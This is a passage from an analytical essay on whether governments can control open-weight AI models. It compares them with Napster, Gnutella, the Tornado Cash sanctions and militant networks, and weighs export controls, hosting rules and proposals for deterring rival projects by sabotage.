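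Robb also left out Raymond's conditions for a bazaar project. Raymond wrote that "one cannot code from the ground up in bazaar style", because volunteers need a working program to improve. Linux followed the design of an older system, Unix, and Raymond's own email program grew out of someone else's. A project also needs a coordinator who can recognize good ideas and keep volunteers interested. Torvalds could not order anyone to work, but he decided what went into Linux. Raymond's bazaar therefore had a hub and a leader of sorts, although anyone who disliked Torvalds's decisions could copy the code and continue without him.

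Raymond's condition fits open-weight models well, although he was not writing about AI. Volunteers can improve a base model only after somebody has paid to train it.

### Napster and the systems that followed it

Napster, which launched in 1999, let people copy music from one another's computers. The songs stayed with the users, but Napster's servers kept the index of who had which song. Record companies sued, and in 2001 an American court ordered Napster to keep copyrighted songs out of its system. Napster went offline that July. The users still had their music and computers, but they could not find each other without the index, so the network broke up when it lost its centre, as the ten-person star network did.

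A replacement without a central index already existed. In March 2000, programmers at a subsidiary of the internet company AOL released Gnutella, a file-sharing program that passed each search from one user's computer to the next. AOL withdrew it within a day, but people had already downloaded it, and others soon worked out how to write compatible programs. If a developer of open-weight models changed its mind after a release, it would likewise be unable to recall the copies people had already downloaded.

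The record and film industries then sued companies that distributed such programs. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that a company could be liable if it encouraged people to infringe copyright, and Grokster closed that year. In 2010 a court ordered LimeWire, the best-known program that used Gnutella, to stop distributing its software. Someone released an unauthorized version within weeks. The courts could close a company and make its software harder to find, but they could not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

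A closed AI model resembles Napster, since its users depend on the company's servers, while an open-weight model is closer to Gnutella. The parallel is weaker for new models. The record industry kept releasing music that file sharers could copy, but open developers need someone to keep training base models and to publish them willingly.

### How Tornado Cash works

Tornado Cash is a closer test because its developers deliberately gave up control of it. In 2020 they made the program impossible to change, even for themselves. It runs on Ethereum, a blockchain on which anyone can see every payment, and hides the link between sender and recipient. A user pays a fixed sum, such as one ether, into a shared pool and keeps a secret code. Later the user proves that they hold one of the codes, without revealing which, and withdraws the same sum to a new address. If 1,000 people have each paid in one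 ether, an observer has a one in a thousand chance of guessing who made a given withdrawal.

On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, alleging that people had used it to launder more than $7 billion. Americans could no longer legally use it. Two days later Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev, one of its three main developers. The main websites for using it went offline, but the program kept running on Ethereum.

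### What the sanctions did

Use fell sharply. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) found that daily deposits dropped by about 83%. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared longer periods and found that average weekly deposits on Ethereum fell by 74%, from 1,184 to 307. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) reported a fall of more than 90% within a month on each of three blockchains.

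The New York figures are probably the safest to rely on. Cristodaro and colleagues put the average on Ethereum before the sanctions at more than 3,800 deposits a week, but their table lists only 201,751 Ethereum deposits up to June 2025. At 3,800 a week, deposits would have reached that total in about a year. The 3,800 figure may come from a busy period, which would make the later fall look steeper.

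This did not require changing the program. Cristodaro and colleagues describe how popular digital wallets blocked the service or displayed warnings, companies that connect users to the blockchain refused to pass on its transactions, and well-known programmers distanced themselves from it. Use fell almost as much on two other blockchains with weaker ties to the United States, perhaps because people reached them through the same wallets. Because each user hides among the others, each departure made the service less private for those who stayed.

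The effect of the sanctions alone is uncertain because the arrest and the loss of the websites came in the same few days. Cristodaro and colleagues also had no similar unsanctioned service for comparison and could not see where all the former users went.

Determined users stayed, and 487 addresses deposited about $63 million between 9 August and 1 October 2022. Brownworth and colleagues found that by the end of 2023 the three smaller Ethereum pools held more than before the sanctions. Cristodaro and colleagues found that all four pools together lost over two thirds of their value within 18 months. These findings could both be true, because most of the money was in the largest pool. But Brownworth and colleagues also found that the largest pool recovered during 2023, which is harder to reconcile with Cristodaro and colleagues' finding.

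Tornado Cash also depended on hubs its developers did not run. Companies called builders choose which transactions go into each new block of Ethereum's record, and twelve of them built about 79% of the blocks. After a judge upheld the sanctions in August 2023, some large builders stopped including Tornado Cash transactions, and two builders then produced over half of the blocks that contained any. Brownworth and colleagues concluded that Ethereum's resistance to censorship was fragile. In principle, though, any other builder could have included the transactions instead.

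### The appeals ruling and the return of users

Six users had challenged the sanctions in court, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in their favour. It held that the Treasury could block only property, and that a program nobody can own, change or stop others from using is not property. By giving up control, the developers had therefore protected the program legally as well as technically. The Treasury lifted the sanctions on 21 March 2025, more than two and a half years after imposing them.

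Cristodaro and colleagues saw no recovery by June 2025. Bitquery, a blockchain data company whose figures run into 2026, reports that Tornado Cash now holds more money than ever but has about a third fewer depositors. Bitquery also says that lifting the sanctions had an effect as quickly as imposing them did. That claim does not fit the Zurich researchers' data for the first three months.

A few large users can distort such figures, so a recovery in the amount of money does not mean that ordinary users have returned. On 23 July 2026 Tornado Cash received 968 deposits worth about $57 million, the most in a day that year, but The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Logs 968 Deposits in Busiest Day of 2026, L2Beat Says* (2026) attributes $44 million of that to one thief.

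Many people had moved to other services. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Crypto privacy after sanctions* concludes that the sanctions did not eliminate demand. According to NewsBTC's *Crypto mixing is back and criminals adapted faster than the rules did*, the Cambridge researchers counted about 16,000 transactions on all such services in 2023 and 32,000 in 2025. The New York researchers' weekly averages for Tornado Cash alone come to about twice the Cambridge total for 2023. The two groups must be counting differently, so only the trend is informative. By 2025 a rival called Railgun, which checks deposits against lists of suspect addresses, handled 71% of transactions. The pressure therefore seems to have moved many users to a service that does some of what governments wanted.

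The prosecutions continued after the sanctions ended. A Dutch court had convicted Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months, and he appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted a second developer, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions. American prosecutors have also charged the third, Roman Semenov. The program has kept running throughout, and would run even if all three men were in prison.

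### Comparing militants with AI developers

Kryś and colleagues compare training without a central coordinator to a blockchain such as Ethereum, and Robb compared insurgents to programmers. The table's comparison of militants with AI developers is an inference from the evidence about each group.

| | Militants | Open AI developers | AI projects are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legality | Already breaking the law | Mostly acting lawfully | Easier to disrupt |
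| Secrecy | Hide their names and plans | Publish both | Easier to find, harder to infiltrate to any purpose |
| Cost of a new attempt | Often very low | Very high for a strong base model, low for a derivative | Easier to disrupt at the base |
| Rarity of skills | Good organizers are rare | Experts are scarce but can change employers | Harder to disrupt |
| What outlives its maker | Texts and recordings | Working models | Harder to disrupt |

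Legality probably matters most. A fine will usually deter a company with customers and investors, but not a man prepared to die in an attack. Most users left Tornado Cash because of a legal risk, although the program worked as well as before. An AI company might likewise stop releasing weights if a regulator told it to. But lawful developers, unlike militants, can also sue, as the users of Tornado Cash did, or lobby, as more than a hundred organizations did in July 2026 when American officials were considering a ban on Chinese models.

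Open developers are easy to find because they want people to know about their work. A government does not need an informer to learn who trained Qwen. Informers gathered evidence against militants, but they also made members distrust one another, which did great harm to the American radical right and perhaps to Anonymous. A government cannot weaken open developers this way, because they publish their work and have little for an informer to betray.

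One person can attack with a knife, and preventing one such attack does little to stop the next person from trying. Training a strong base model, by contrast, requires thousands of expensive chips. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs in 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households. If a government stopped a developer's project, the developer would need to find that much money and power again. Derivatives are more like lone attacks, since many people can afford to make one and stopping one hardly affects the rest.

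The loss of a skilled militant can stop a group's operations for some time. Al-Qaeda's plots in the West nearly ceased while Rashid Rauf was in a Pakistani prison. AI researchers are also hard to replace, but they keep their skills when a government closes their company. They can take jobs elsewhere, as some of Covenant AI's collaborators did after it left Bittensor. Many also publish their methods, so other people can learn them without meeting the researchers.

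A movement that wants to keep frightening people has to keep carrying out attacks, but a released model goes on working without its developer. It is even harder to disrupt than Tornado Cash, which needed the Ethereum network and many users. A model on someone's own computer works just as well if everyone else deletes it. A network that trains a new model is more like Tornado Cash because it needs many participants, and legal pressure might drive enough of them away to stop it.

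### Lawful means against AI developers

States use force against militants who are planning to kill people and will not stop when told to. Neither is true of ordinary AI developers. Arresting or killing people for publishing a legal model would be a grave injustice, and it would not remove any copies of the model. If a model is too dangerous to release, a government can ban its release and enforce the ban against the company, much as it does with unsafe medicines. It can also use export controls to limit who gets advanced chips, require licences for the largest training runs, and make hosting companies remove particular models.

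Hosting rules would work much like the restrictions on Tornado Cash. Most people would stop using a banned model, but those with a copy and a strong reason could continue. Some people with legitimate uses would probably lose access, as people who wanted financial privacy did.

Controls on computation act before anyone has a model to copy. Kryś and colleagues expect chip export controls to remain useful even if decentralized training improves, because such training still needs many chips. But Ansari points out that the controls themselves give officials no way to check who uses a chip after its sale or whether someone has diverted it through another country. Rules based on the amount of computation rely on developers' self-reported figures. A 2023 American executive order required reports on large training runs and computing clusters, but a new administration revoked it in January 2025.

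Governments could instead require cloud companies to verify large customers' identities, as banks do, though a customer might divide the work among several companies. Chips could eventually measure and report their own use. Ansari cites an estimate that leading manufacturers would need 18 months to four years to develop this feature, and that it would take another four years to become widespread.

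### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists have nevertheless proposed using the threat of force against the largest AI projects. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), argue that a state trying to gain overwhelming power through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war it could not survive. The options range from spying and covert cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres. They propose this for rival governments' most advanced projects, and recommend other measures, such as tighter control of chips and model weights, to keep dangerous AI from terrorists.

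Physical attacks need a fixed site. Cyberattacks don't, but the attacker still has to identify the project and find a system whose failure would stop it. Even large companies no longer always train a model in one place. Kryś and colleagues note that OpenAI used several data centres for GPT-4.5, as Google did for Gemini 1.5. This gives a saboteur more targets, but they are still large buildings owned by one company or run on its behalf.

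Sabotaging a run like the one that produced Pluralis-8B would be much stranger, because the contributed computers belonged to many owners, and a state that attacked them might be attacking its own citizens or people in friendly countries. The state would do better to disable the company's Authorizer or the computers that handled the first and last stages of the model. A network without such hubs would have no obvious target, but nobody has yet trained a leading model on one. In either case, the threat of sabotage could work only before a model's release.
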